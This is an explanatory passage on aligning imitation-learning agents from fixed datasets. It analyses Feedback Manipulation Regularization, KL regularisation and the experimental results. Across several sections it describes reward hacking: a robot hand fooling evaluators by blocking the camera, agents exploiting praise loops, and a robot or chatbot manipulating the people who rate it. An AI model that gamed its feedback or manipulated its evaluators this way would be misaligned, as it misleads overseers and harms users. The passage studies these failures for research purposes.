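# Aligning imitation-learning agents from a fixed dataset, and regularisation against exploited feedback

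## Learning from a fixed set of demonstrations and feedback

Imitation learning trains a system to act by giving it records of someone else acting. Reinforcement learning, the other common way to train a system to make a series of decisions, uses a numerical score called the reward. The system acts and receives a score, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent. Developers can combine the two methods when they have stored demonstrations and human judgements about behaviour, but cannot or will not let the system practise. The judgements then replace the reward. Because they are an imperfect record of what people want, a system trained hard to get good judgements can get them while behaving badly. A common remedy is to add a term to the training objective that keeps the system's behaviour close to the demonstrations.

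Suppose a company has a delivery robot that carries parcels along pavements. At each moment the robot is in some situation *s* (its position, the camera image, the colour of the light at the crossing) and takes an action *a*, such as driving on, waiting or turning. Its policy, π, is the rule, usually a neural network, that gives the probability π(a|s) of each action in each situation. For some months human operators drove the robot by remote control, and the company kept a log of each situation and the action the operator took. Reviewers later watched parts of the log and noted what they thought of the driving. The log and the reviewers' notes make up the fixed dataset, and nothing enters it once training has begun.

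### Copying the operators

The simplest use of the log is behavioural cloning, which raises the probability of the actions the operators took. Poole and Lee (2026), in *Feedback Manipulation Regularization*, write its loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, as

$$\mathcal{L}_{BC}(\pi) = -\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(s,a)\in D}\log \pi(a\mid s)$$

where D is the set of recorded pairs and |D| is their number. In words: for every recorded situation, take the probability that the policy gives to the operator's action, take its logarithm, average over the log and change the sign. An action to which the policy gave probability 0.9 adds 0.11 to the sum before averaging, and one to which it gave 0.1 adds 2.30. If the log contains 100 arrivals at the same red light, and the operators waited in 90 of them and drove on in 10, the loss is lowest for a policy that waits with probability 0.9.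 The formula gives every pair the same weight, so the clone picks up the operators' bad habits in proportion to how often they showed them.

A clone is attractive here because it has no score to exploit, but its small errors grow. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes an older result for a clone that errs at a rate ε in situations like those in the log. Over a delivery of H decisions, the best possible guarantee on the number of mistakes is H²ε, up to a constant factor, even when every recorded action is right. This is because a single mistake can take the robot somewhere the operators never drove, where ε no longer applies and the robot may go on making mistakes until the delivery ends. With 200 decisions and an error rate of one in a thousand, H²ε is 40 mistakes, compared with 0.2 if the number grew only as Hε. The developer can get the Hε guarantee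 by letting the clone drive and having an expert mark the right action in the places it reaches, but that requires new data.

### Two kinds of judgement

Evaluative feedback is a judgement that a single action or stretch of behaviour is good, bad or neutral. In Poole and Lee's scheme, a reviewer labels an action in a particular situation 1, −1 or 0, and their method, Feedback Manipulation Regularization, uses those labels to adjust the policy's probabilities directly. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) uses a scale from 1 to 10 for clips of up to 50 steps. In preference feedback, the reviewer watches two clips and picks the one that shows better behaviour.

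Most methods first fit a reward model to the judgements, a network that gives a number to any situation and action, including those that no reviewer saw. With ratings this is ordinary regression. Metz and colleagues add up the predicted rewards over a clip and minimise the squared gap between the total and the rating. A preference supplies no number to aim at, so the method needs an assumption about how reviewers choose. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning paired comparisons into scores:

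$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R_A}}{e^{R_A}+e^{R_B}}$$

Here R_A is the total predicted reward of clip A, R_B that of clip B, and the left side is the probability that the reviewer prefers A. Totals of 2 and 1 give a probability of 73%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the reviewers' actual choices as probable as possible.

The formula depends only on the difference between the totals, so totals of 102 and 101 also give 73%, as do −5 and −6. Comparisons between clips of equal length therefore do not determine the reward's zero point, and a reward fitted to them cannot show that both clips were bad. Poole and Lee argue for evaluative feedback because of this kind of ambiguity, since a reviewer comparing two wrong behaviours still prefers the less wrong one. They add that pairs drawn at random seldom isolate the behaviour that matters.

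Christiano and colleagues found that people could give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. On simulated robots, a reward model fitted to comparisons also worked much better than one fitted to the exact total reward of each clip, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much. On Atari games, neither approach consistently worked better. The choice therefore depends on the task, and on whether the developer needs to know that something is bad or only that it is worse than an alternative.

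Whichever kind of judgement is used, the result is a proxy reward, the score that training maximises in place of what people want. Feedback exploitation, which most of the literature calls reward hacking, is behaviour that scores well on the proxy but is worse by the standard of what people wanted. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines "worse" relative to a base policy, so reward hacking has occurred when maximising a plausible proxy leaves the policy with less true reward than the base policy earned. For the robot, that would mean driving worse than the clone of its operators. A related term, overoptimisation, means training past the point where a higher proxy reward still goes with better behaviour.

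There is only weak evidence that a developer can spot a dangerous proxy by checking how well it predicts judgements held back from training. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), reward models that differed markedly in how well they predicted preferences led to policies of similar performance across 12 offline control tasks. Flawless labels do not guarantee a good result either. Metz and colleagues generated their feedback by computer from a known reward, so it contained no mistakes. On two of their simulated bodies, a swimmer and a four-legged "ant", policies trained on the learned rewards still did significantly worse than policies trained on the real one.

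### Training without acting

In online training, the policy acts, and the developer records what happens and uses the record for the next update. Reviewers can judge new behaviour as it appears. In offline training, the developer collects the data once, trains on them, and only then lets the policy act. Yin, Wang and Wang (2025) argue in *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* that people train offline because experiments in the real setting are often unsafe, illegal or costly. Without trial and error, however, the learner may have no way to discover a good shortcut that no operator ever took.

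*From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) describes the usual procedure for learning from preferences, in which the developer fits a reward model to the stored comparisons, uses it to label every step in the log with a reward, and then runs a standard offline reinforcement learning algorithm on the log. The same setup applies to language models, with the prompt as the situation and the response as the action. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) states the problem this way, with a fixed set of comparisons and a true reward that the learner never observes.

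The learning algorithm must also estimate the value of an action, which is the total reward to expect from taking it and then carrying on. For the robot, this combines the reward model's guess at what reviewers would think of a manoeuvre with a guess at where the manoeuvre leads. This is why Levine and colleagues describe offline learning as answering "what if" questions. A policy that is to drive better than the operators has to do something they did not do, and the log contains the least information about those actions. Coverage is the extent to which the dataset contains the situations and actions that a policy would produce.

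### The regularised objective

Nearly every method that keeps a policy close to demonstrations while it pursues a score has an objective of this general form:

$$\max_{\pi}\; J(\pi,\hat r)\;-\;\lambda\, D(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

J is the expected total proxy reward from running the policy, and r̂ is the reward model. The reference policy, π_ref, is usually the behavioural clone. D measures how far the learner has moved from the reference, and λ is a weight that the developer sets. The subtracted part is the regularisation term. With λ at zero, the learner is trained only to maximise the proxy reward, and with a very large λ it stays a clone.

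For D, the usual choice in training language models on human feedback is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence. In a given situation it is

$$D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}$$

which is the average log-ratio between the learner's probabilities and the reference policy's, with the learner's own probabilities as the weights. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

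In the red-light example, the reference policy waits with probability 0.9 and drives on with probability 0.1. A learner that does each half the time has a divergence of 0.5 × log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.1) = −0.29 + 0.80, or 0.51 nats. The divergence is 1.76 nats for a learner that drives on nine times in ten, and 2.30 for one that always drives on. If the operators had never driven on, the reference probability would be zero, and any chance of the learner driving on would make the divergence infinite. The divergence also depends on the order of the two policies. Swapping them for the learner that does each half the time gives 0.37 nats instead of 0.51.

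The effect of the weight λ can be calculated for a single decision. The best policy under a KL term multiplies each reference probability by e^(r̂/λ) and rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose the reference policy drives on with probability 0.10, and the reward model gives driving on a score of 1 and waiting a score of 0. The probability of driving on rises to 0.23 with λ = 1 and to 0.94 with λ = 0.2. The calculation is the same whether the reviewers approved of driving on because the signal was broken and the road empty, or because they overlooked a cyclist. A regularisation term limits how far both correct and mistaken scores can move the policy. Whether that helps depends on where the score is wrong and how good the reference policy is.

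### Four ways in which feedback misleads

The most obvious problem is that evaluators make mistakes, and the dataset stores them as labels. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post about experiments by Christiano and colleagues, describes a well-known case. A simulated robot meant to grasp an object instead put its hand between the object and the camera, and evaluators rewarded it because it looked like a grasp from their angle. Training was online, so the researchers could add thick lines to the image to make depth easier to judge, and collect more accurate feedback from then on. In a fixed dataset, the mistaken labels would have stayed.

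Careless errors are less worrying than errors that every evaluator makes from the same camera angle. Random slips in both directions largely cancel out over thousands of labels, and Christiano and colleagues also allowed for them by fitting their reward model with a 10% chance that the evaluator answers at random. Shared errors do not cancel out, and this allowance does not correct them, because the mistaken labels agree with one another.

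A reward model or value estimate can also mislead the policy about actions that nobody gave feedback on. Both produce a number for every action, whether or not the log contains anything like it, and a policy that maximises this number tends to choose actions for which it is too high. Suppose that at some junction there are 100 actions that no operator ever tried, all of them worth 0. The estimate for each has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The estimates are right on average, but the policy takes the action with the highest estimate, which will be about 2.5 on average even though the action is worth 0. The policy will almost always choose that action over one from the log that is worth 1 and has been estimated perfectly. With ten untested actions, the highest estimate averages 1.5, and with a thousand it averages 3.2.

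The error can spread through a sequence of decisions. Many algorithms compute the value of a step from the highest value available at the next one, so the false 2.5 at the junction raises the estimates for every street that leads there. An online learner would drive to the junction, try the action, receive 0 and correct its estimate, but an offline learner cannot run that test. *Efficient Robotic Manipulation Through Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning and Goal-Aware State Information* (2021) calls the result "serious overestimation" of values for actions outside the data. The standard response is pessimism, which means scoring actions by a low estimate of their value where there is little data. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Ni, Jain and colleagues, 2026) calls such conservatism the dominant design principle of the field.

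Christiano and colleagues separated this problem from evaluators' mistakes in a variant of their Atari experiment. They gathered comparisons only at the beginning of training, and the labels came from a program that read the true game score, so there was no human error in them. The policy soon reached situations that the early clips did not contain, where the reward model captured only part of the true reward. On Pong, a table-tennis game, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence. The researchers concluded that, in general, feedback has to continue during training. If anything, their test was milder than fully offline learning, because only the feedback was fixed and the policy could still gain new experience by playing the game.

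A third possibility is that the demonstrations themselves earn good marks by exploiting the evaluator's judgement. Suppose the reviewers see only a final photograph of the parcel on the doorstep. The operators know this, and some drop parcels from a height and then nudge them upright for the picture. The log is now full of rough handling with excellent marks. The learner can pick up this behaviour without extrapolating, since it is common in the data and the reward model predicts its marks correctly. Staying close to the demonstrations does not prevent this, because the reference policy drops parcels too. Even plain behavioural cloning, which uses no reward, would copy the habit.

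Finally, the policy can influence its evaluators. For example, the delivery robot might have a speaker and continue training on customers' ratings as they arrive. If asking for five stars at the door brings better ratings for the same service, training will make the robot ask. A chatbot that learns from its users' approval has far more ways to influence them, including outright manipulation. In both cases, the policy changes the person giving the judgement, and training reinforces this only if the change affects a later label.

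A strictly fixed dataset prevents the policy from influencing its evaluators. Every label was in place before the new policy took its first action, so the policy can't change the labels or the reward model fitted to them. The other three problems remain because they don't require contact between the policy and its evaluators. The dataset still contains the mistaken labels and the operators' tricks, and the untested actions are still untested. The robot may even learn offline to ask for five stars, if operators did so in the demonstrations and their ratings rose. The protection also lasts only as long as the dataset stays closed. If a company deploys the robot, collects a season of customer ratings and trains the next version on them, the policy can influence the labels again, even if each round of training is offline.

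## How Feedback Manipulation Regularization works

Feedback Manipulation Regularization (FMR) trains a policy by imitation and adds a loss term that raises the probability of actions that reviewers liked and lowers the probability of those they disliked. "Manipulation" refers to this reshaping of the policy, not to people or agents tampering with feedback. Poole and Lee neither claim nor test any resistance to tampering.

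The word "regularization" can mislead, since in this field it usually means a term that keeps a policy close to the demonstrations. Poole and Lee use it for the feedback term, which pulls the policy away from the demonstrations. In FMR, the imitation loss keeps the policy close to them.

### Demonstrations and labels

FMR needs an expert set of demonstrations, which is often small and shows the behaviour the developer wants, and an imperfect set, which mixes useful behaviour with mistakes and aimless wandering. In Poole and Lee's experiments, the imperfect set always had 50 demonstrations and the expert set had between 10 and 50. For the delivery robot, the expert set might be a few deliveries by the company's best operator, and the imperfect set the logs of everyone else. The learner imitates both sets. When expert demonstrations are scarce, Poole and Lee repeat them in training until the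 two sets are roughly equal in size, so that the learner does not adopt bad habits simply because it sees more examples of them.

Reviewers normally label only the imperfect set, since the expert set should need no correction. Each label, h, is 1, −1 or 0. When people did the labelling, they watched a replay and pressed a key for good or bad. The software matched each key press to the nearest recorded state and used a 600-millisecond window to determine which actions the press covered.

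The window allows for people's delayed reactions, which were also a problem in earlier work on training agents by key press. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, introduced TAMER, in which a person watches a live agent and signals approval or disapproval. The program fits a model that predicts the person's signal for any situation and action, and the agent takes the action with the highest prediction. In one task the agent acted about every 150 milliseconds, too fast for anyone to judge single actions, so Knox and Stone spread each signal evenly over the agent's actions from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds earlier. Nine people also trained agents to play Tetris, and by the third game these agents cleared about 66 lines on average. The best programs that learned from the game score alone eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but they needed thousands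 of games.

Judging a task also takes less skill than doing it. In *Deep TAMER* (2017), a neural-network version of TAMER, nine people trained agents to play a bowling video game, and after 15 minutes every agent matched or beat its trainer's average score. This supports collecting judgements as well as demonstrations, but it does not favour evaluative labels over preferences, because comparing two clips takes no more skill than labelling one.

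Poole and Lee claim that evaluative labels can not only show that something is bad outright but also mark the moment when a demonstration goes wrong. If an operator drives well for a minute and then mounts the kerb, a reviewer can put −1 on the turn towards the kerb, whereas a comparison of two one-minute clips would show only that something in one of them was worse. Poole and Lee suspect that labels matter most at such points. FMR also trains the policy in a single stage, without first fitting a separate reward model as most preference methods do.

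### From a label to a loss

In machine learning, a temperature is usually a single number that makes all of a model's choices more or less even. FMR gives each action its own temperature, τ, and divides the action's probability by it. The developer chooses a number β greater than 1, which is 10 in most of Poole and Lee's experiments, and the label decides where it goes:

| Label on the recorded action | Temperature of that action | Temperature of every other action |
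|---|---|---|
| −1 | β | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | β |

A disliked action therefore has its probability divided by β, and a liked action gains because the division applies to all its rivals. Rescaling the results to sum to one gives a target policy:

$$\tilde\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{\pi(a\mid s)/\tau_a}{Z(s)},\qquad Z(s)=\sum_b \frac{\pi(b\mid s)}{\tau_b}$$

Suppose the robot drives on at a red light with probability 0.8 and waits with probability 0.2, and a reviewer has scored driving on as −1. Dividing 0.8 by 10 gives 0.08. After rescaling, the target policy drives on with probability 0.29 and waits with probability 0.71.

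The next step measures the KL divergence from the learner to this target, an order that machine-learning papers call the reverse KL. Because the target is built from the learner's own probabilities, those probabilities cancel inside the logarithm:

$$D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\tilde\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[\log\tau_a]+\log Z(s)$$

Poole and Lee's final loss keeps the expected log-temperature and drops log Z:

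$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{IL}+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}[\log\tau]$$

L_IL is the loss of whichever imitation algorithm the developer uses, and α sets the strength of the feedback. The expectation averages over the recorded situations and the actions the current policy would choose in them.

The effect of dropping log Z depends on whether the target changes during an update. If the program computes the target from the current policy and then holds it fixed for the training step, Z is constant. Because the probabilities always sum to one, log Z then adds nothing to the gradient (the direction in which training moves the network's parameters), so the simplified loss has exactly the same gradient as the full divergence.

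If the target moves with the policy, log Z has its own gradient, so the gradients of the two objectives differ, sometimes in sign. Let p be the probability of the one disliked action, with β = 10. The full divergence is then 2.30p + log(1 − 0.9p), which is zero at both p = 0 and p = 1. It is zero at p = 1 because a policy that always takes the disliked action has no other action to shift probability to, so rescaling leaves it unchanged. The divergence peaks at about p = 0.68. A robot that drives on 80% of the time is past the peak, and training on the full divergence with a moving target would push it to drive on more often. The simplified term, 2.30p, always pushes p down, so dropping log Z improves the objective here as well as simplifying it.

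FMR can be added to many imitation algorithms because it needs only action probabilities. Some algorithms instead learn a value for each action, so Poole and Lee first turn these values into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates them and rescales the results to sum to one. This works poorly when the values are large. Values of 1 and 0 become probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27, but values of 10 and 0 become 0.99995 and 0.00005, which leaves little room for feedback to shift them.

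### The feedback term as a one-step reward

Poole and Lee describe FMR as something like entropy regularisation under human control, entropy being a measure of how evenly a policy spreads its probability over actions. The algebra supports a plainer reading, which is an interpretation of their formula and not their own account. It starts from a second temperature rule, which they propose for extending the method to continuous actions such as steering angles. In this rule the recorded action gets temperature β⁻ʰ and every other action keeps a temperature of 1. The logarithm of β⁻ʰ is −h log β, so the extra term in the loss becomes

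$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}[\log\tau]=-\alpha\log\beta\;\mathbb{E}[h(s,a)]$$

where h counts as zero for any action without a label. Making this term small is the same as making the expected feedback large. The labels therefore act as a reward for the current action alone, with no account of what happens afterwards.

The reading also covers the rule in the table above. The two rules are identical for a negative label. For a positive label, the first rule contributes log β × (1 − π(a|s)), and the second contributes −log β × π(a|s). These terms differ by log β, which does not depend on the policy, so both rules have the same gradient. Poole and Lee compared the rules experimentally and found negligible differences, with success rates on the two navigation tasks differing by at most 0.6 percentage points. This result follows from the algebra when actions are discrete, and the remaining gaps are presumably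 noise between runs.

α and β act as a single setting because they enter the loss only as the product α log β. Raising β from 10 to 1,000 triples the strength of the feedback, and so does raising α from 1 to 3.

The extra term closely resembles an older method called COACH. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, trained a live agent by using the trainer's signal directly to change the policy, without first fitting a model of the signal as TAMER does. For labels f of −1, 0 and 1, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) gives the average direction of COACH's update as

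$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\left[f\,\nabla\log\pi(a\mid s)\right]$$

FMR's feedback term updates the policy in the same form as COACH, with h in place of f and α log β as a multiplier. FMR with behavioural cloning is therefore roughly cloning plus COACH, except that the situations come from a stored log instead of the agent's own behaviour.

That change affects what the labels mean. MacGlashan and colleagues asked people online to train a virtual dog to reach a goal without crossing certain cells, giving feedback on a scale from −50 to 50. The dog's behaviour was scripted so that its last run always took the same safe but roundabout route, and only its earlier runs differed. People judged the last run by whether the dog had improved. Its first step received an average of 9.8 when the dog had previously walked straight through the forbidden cells, −10.8 when it had previously taken the best route,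 and −18.3 when it had taken the roundabout route all along.

COACH is designed for this, and assumes that feedback measures how much better an action is than the learner's current behaviour, so praise for a good action fades as the learner adopts it. With a fixed dataset, the reviewer never sees the learner, so any comparison is with the demonstrators' behaviour. A reviewer who has watched an hour of reckless driving may give mediocre driving a 1, and the label will still be a 1 when the learner drives better than that. This weakens Poole and Lee's case for evaluative feedback, because their labels may be less absolute than they look. For the navigation tasks, they told the evaluator to judge movement against a particular desired path, which should reduce the problem.

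Good evidence supports looking only one step ahead. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone examined what happens when an agent adds up future human feedback, as ordinary reinforcement learning does with reward. They took 19 models of trainers' feedback from the earlier TAMER work, on a task in which a car has to climb out of a valley, and varied the discount factor. At a discount factor of 0 the agent considers only the next signal, and at 1 it counts all future signals equally. At 1, the agent performed as badly as possible with all 19 models, yet every model predicted more human reward per attempt than at 0.

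This happens because people praise more than they scold. In earlier experiments, 45 of 46 trainers gave more positive feedback than negative. If a loop of behaviour earns slightly more praise than blame, an agent that adds up future praise will repeat it forever, because reaching the goal ends the episode and stops the praise. Knox and Stone call this the positive circuits problem, and it is a clear case of feedback exploitation. The 19 trainers had been teaching a short-sighted agent, which might have shaped their feedback, so the researchers repeated the test with 42 new trainers who taught an agent that already used the discount factor under test. Agents still reached the goal less often as the discount factor rose. The argument applies to tasks that end when the agent reaches a goal, such as delivering a parcel.

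FMR's feedback term cannot create such a loop because it never adds labels up over time. It also does not need to predict where an action leads, and such predictions are a common source of inflated values in offline learning. (When Poole and Lee also apply the term to an algorithm's value estimates, the algorithm's own updates may carry some of its effect to other situations.) The drawback is that the reviewer has to look ahead instead. If the robot scrapes a wall at the end of a narrow alley and the reviewer marks only the scrape, the term does not discourage entering the alley unless the 600-millisecond window reaches back that far.

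### What holds the policy near the data

If FMR used only the feedback term, the best policy would put all its probability on the action with the highest label in each situation, however unreliable that label was. The imitation loss prevents this. *Robust Intervention Learning from Emergency Stop Interventions* (2026) reports a similar effect in a setting where people interrupt a robot when it is about to go wrong. Training on the interruptions alone made the robot forget its existing policy, and it then needed highly informative interruptions to succeed. Adding a term that kept it close to that policy let it combine the policy with the interruptions and succeed much more often.

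With behavioural cloning, the imitation loss equals the KL divergence from the data to the learner, plus a constant. FMR therefore fits the general regularised objective, with feedback as the proxy reward and a weight λ of 1/(α log β) on staying close to the data. The usual KL term is measured from the learner to the reference policy, so it puts an infinite penalty on any action that the demonstrators never took. FMR reverses the direction, which makes the penalty infinite when the learner gives zero probability to an action that they did take. Cloning with FMR can therefore make a demonstrated bad habit rare but never remove it, and it has no special penalty for actions that are absent from the data.

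Both effects appear in a situation that the log contains only once. If the recorded action is labelled −1, the loss for that situation is −log x + α log β × x, where x is the action's probability. With the default settings, the minimum is at x = 1/2.30, or 0.43. Neither term determines how the other 57% is distributed. Every unlabelled action counts as zero, so the loss is the same whether that probability goes to waiting or to reversing into traffic. In practice, the network distributes it according to what it has learned in similar situations, which is why the expert demonstrations need to include some. If α log β is below 1, the minimum is at x = 1 and the label has no effect in that situation. This would happen with β = 1.5 and α = 1, a combination that Poole and Lee tried with a different imitation algorithm.

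### A worked example

Suppose the robot's data contain many samples of one situation, a red light at a crossing. In 80% of them the operator drove on, and reviewers gave each of these a −1. In the other 20% the operator waited, and those samples have no label. With x as the learned probability of driving on, and β = 10, behavioural cloning with FMR minimises

$$-0.8\ln x-0.2\ln(1-x)+0.8\,\alpha\ln(10)\,x$$

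The first two terms are the cloning loss. The last is the feedback term, and its factor of 0.8 is there because only 80% of the samples have a label. Setting the slope to zero gives a quadratic equation in x, with these solutions:

| Feedback weight α | Probability of driving on | Entropy of the policy (nats) | Probability with KL in the usual order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (cloning alone) | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
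| 1 | 0.37 | 0.66 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.00000004 |

At the default weight of 1, the robot goes from usually driving on to usually waiting, but it still runs the light more than a third of the time. Labelling the waiting samples 1 as well would lower that probability only slightly, to 0.31. The right-hand column shows the results for the same feedback with the usual KL term, which measures distance from the learner to the data. The two versions hardly differ at α = 1. At α = 10, the robot still drives on about once in 23 arrivals with FMR, compared with once in 25 million with the usual KL term.

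Poole and Lee write in their conclusion that negative feedback increases entropy and positive feedback decreases it, but they write the opposite in an appendix with heat maps of the trained policies. Neither statement holds in general. The entropy column shows that, in this example, a negative label on the most common action first raises entropy, as the two choices become more equally likely, and then lowers it once waiting becomes the more likely choice. "Human-controlled entropy" is therefore a poor guide to what a label will do. The label's effect on the action's own probability is more dependable, because the feedback term always lowers the probability of a disliked action and raises that of a liked one.

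The same calculation applies when the labels are wrong. Suppose the light was stuck on red and a steward outside the camera's view was waving vehicles across. Driving on was correct, and the operators did it 80% of the time, but every reviewer marked it as running a red light. The numbers stay the same, so cloning alone would have produced a robot that acts correctly in 80% of cases, and FMR with α = 1 cuts that to 37%.

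Independent slips do less harm. The feedback term depends only on the average label, so if reviewers who mean to press −1 hit the wrong key one time in ten, the average is −0.8 and the pull is a fifth weaker. In the original example, where driving on was a mistake, the probability of driving on would then be 0.44 instead of 0.37. Shared errors keep their full pull, because nothing in the loss estimates how reliable a label is. Expert demonstrations at the same crossing would help by adding correctly handled samples to the imitation data. Without them, a developer who distrusts the labels can only lower α, which weakens the correct labels by the same factor.

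## What the Feedback Manipulation Regularization experiments found

In all five simulated tasks that Poole and Lee tested, FMR made a policy trained on good and bad demonstrations break the rules less often. However, the labels in these tests were reliable, and in four of the five tasks a policy that copied only the good demonstrations broke the rules even less often.

### Tasks and measurements

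The tasks are adapted from Safety Gymnasium, a collection of simulated environments that return a cost whenever the agent breaks a safety rule. In two of the tasks, PathM and PathBB, the agent has to reach a goal without entering hazard zones. The desired route runs diagonally through the middle of the arena in PathM and along the bottom in PathBB. People recorded 50 expert demonstrations of each route, all of which reached the goal without touching a hazard. They also recorded a single set of 50 imperfect demonstrations, used for both tasks, in which they explored the arena and circled the goal without reaching it. Most of these cross the middle, and only a few go round the edge. An evaluator labelled the imperfect demonstrations separately for each task, giving 1 for movement along or towards the desired route and −1 for movement away from it.

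In the other three tasks, a simulated swimmer (SlowSwim), one-legged hopper (SlowHop) and two-legged walker (SlowWalk) have to move forward without exceeding a speed limit. All the demonstrations came from agents trained by reinforcement learning, and the imperfect demonstrations came from several stages of an agent's training. The labels also came from a program, which gave −1 to every step that broke the limit and gave no positive labels.

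Each learner trained on 10, 25 or 50 expert demonstrations together with the 50 imperfect ones. Poole and Lee repeated every run with five random seeds and averaged the last ten evaluations, each of 50 episodes. They report the success rate for navigation and, for the speed tasks, the total reward scaled so that the expert demonstrations score 1. Misalignment is the share of steps that incur a cost. An agent that stood still in a safe place would have a misalignment of zero, so misalignment means little without the success rate.

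For success rates, the standard deviations in the paper's tables match the spread of single episodes, which depends only on the rate itself (a rate of 0.855 always gives 0.352). They therefore do not show how much the five training runs differed.

### The learners

Poole and Lee added FMR to four imitation algorithms. One is behavioural cloning. Another is IQ-Learn, which learns a value for each action and turns the values into a policy, so that it needs no separate reward model. (The paper abbreviates it to IQL, which elsewhere usually means a different algorithm, implicit Q-learning.)

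DemoDICE compares occupancy measures. A policy's occupancy measure is how often it visits each pair of situation and action when it runs. Yue, Hua and colleagues (2024), in *OLLIE*, give a closely related objective for learning from expert and imperfect data together:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\rho^\pi}\left[\log\frac{\rho^E(s,a)}{\rho^O(s,a)}\right]-D_{KL}(\rho^\pi\,\|\,\rho^O)$$

Here ρ^π is the learner's occupancy measure, ρ^E is the distribution of pairs in the expert data, and ρ^O is the distribution in all the data. The first term rewards behaviour that is more typical of the experts than of the whole dataset. A pair that makes up 4% of the expert data and 1% of all the data gets a reward of log 4, or 1.39. The second term keeps the learner's behaviour close to the dataset, and DemoDICE gives this term extra weight. Yue and colleagues argue that DemoDICE solves its version of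 the problem with biased gradient estimates.

ReCOIL also matches occupancy measures, but it mixes the same imperfect data into both the learner's visits and the experts' visits before comparing them. This makes the comparison possible even where the expert data are thin. ReCOIL was the strongest of the four algorithms without feedback.

For comparison, Poole and Lee used the same labels with two other methods. DVL is an offline reinforcement learning algorithm from the same family as ReCOIL, and they gave it the labels as rewards to add up over time. Contrastive preference learning (CPL) trains a policy directly on pairs of clips. It uses the Bradley–Terry formula, but replaces a clip's total reward with the log-probabilities that the policy gives to the clip's actions. To make the pairs, Poole and Lee cut the data into 64-step clips, added up the labels in each, and treated the clip with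 the higher total as preferred. They also gave both methods a positive label on every expert step, because the methods could do much worse without it.

### Results with ten expert demonstrations

The table shows the hardest setting, with 10 expert and 50 imperfect demonstrations. In each cell, the first number is the success rate or scaled reward and the second is misalignment. The last column shows a clone trained only on the 10 expert demonstrations.

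| Task | ReCOIL | ReCOIL with FMR | CPL | DVL | Cloning, experts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PathM | 0.855 / 0.150 | 0.947 / 0.020 | 0.565 / 0.302 | 0.520 / 0.308 | 0.710 / 0.167 |
| PathBB | 0.592 / 0.237 | 0.708 / 0.097 | 0.573 / 0.273 | 0.400 / 0.287 | 0.854 / 0.068 |
| SlowSwim | 0.967 / 0.018 | 1.002 / 0.001 | 1.000 / 0.004 | 0.993 / 0.056 | 0.999 / 0.0004 |
| SlowHop | 1.067 / 0.157 | 0.986 / 0.066 | 0.995 / 0.071 | 1.135 / 0.248 | 0.974 / 0.014 |
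| SlowWalk | 0.746 / 0.344 | 0.690 / 0.165 | 0.562 / 0.414 | 0.943 / 0.305 | 0.944 / 0.071 |

FMR lowered ReCOIL's misalignment on every task. On PathM, adding labels reduced the share of steps the agent spent in hazards from 15% to 2%, and the agent also reached the goal more often. Weaker algorithms gained more. With 25 expert demonstrations on PathM, FMR raised the success rate of cloning both sets of data from 37% to 88% of episodes and lowered misalignment from 0.42 to 0.10.

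In the speed tasks, a scaled reward above 1 often suggests that the agent is breaking the speed limit, since moving faster earns more reward. On SlowHop with 25 expert demonstrations, cloning scored 1.26 and broke the limit in 51% of steps. FMR lowered the score to 1.05 and the violations to 20% of steps. FMR was least successful on SlowWalk. Poole and Lee doubled α for this task and gave every expert step a label of 1, but FMR still lost some reward while cutting misalignment by about half.

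The paper's headline figure, a reduction in misalignment of up to 98%, comes from SlowSwim, where ReCOIL without labels already broke the limit in fewer than 2% of steps. Poole and Lee also write that FMR cut misalignment on SlowHop by 75% across all algorithms and data ratios, but their tables give between 42% and 66% for ReCOIL.

FMR's lead over CPL is partly due to ReCOIL, because Poole and Lee compared CPL only with FMR and ReCOIL combined. Comparing CPL with cloning plus FMR is fairer, and the paper's tables allow this at 25 expert demonstrations. Cloning with FMR had lower misalignment than CPL on PathM (0.10 against 0.16) and SlowWalk (0.21 against 0.33). The two were level on PathBB at 0.20, and CPL had much lower misalignment on SlowHop (0.02 against 0.20). These results do not support a general claim that step-by-step labels work better in FMR than as preferences.

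The comparison also provides little evidence about preferences that people give directly. CPL's preferences came from adding up the labels in each clip, so a clip with 30 good steps and 10 bad ones beats a clip with 15 good steps and no bad ones. A person might have preferred the second clip because of the bad steps in the first.

DVL's results on the navigation tasks fit Knox and Stone's warning about adding up praise in a task that ends at a goal. DVL used a discount factor of 0.99, which makes an endless run of steps labelled 1 worth 100, while 20 such steps followed by the goal are worth 18. The imperfect demonstrations contain a lot of circling around the goal, so the data included loops that DVL's agents could have learned. Poole and Lee do not report whether the agents circled, and circling would not explain why they entered hazards so often.

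### Leaving out the imperfect demonstrations

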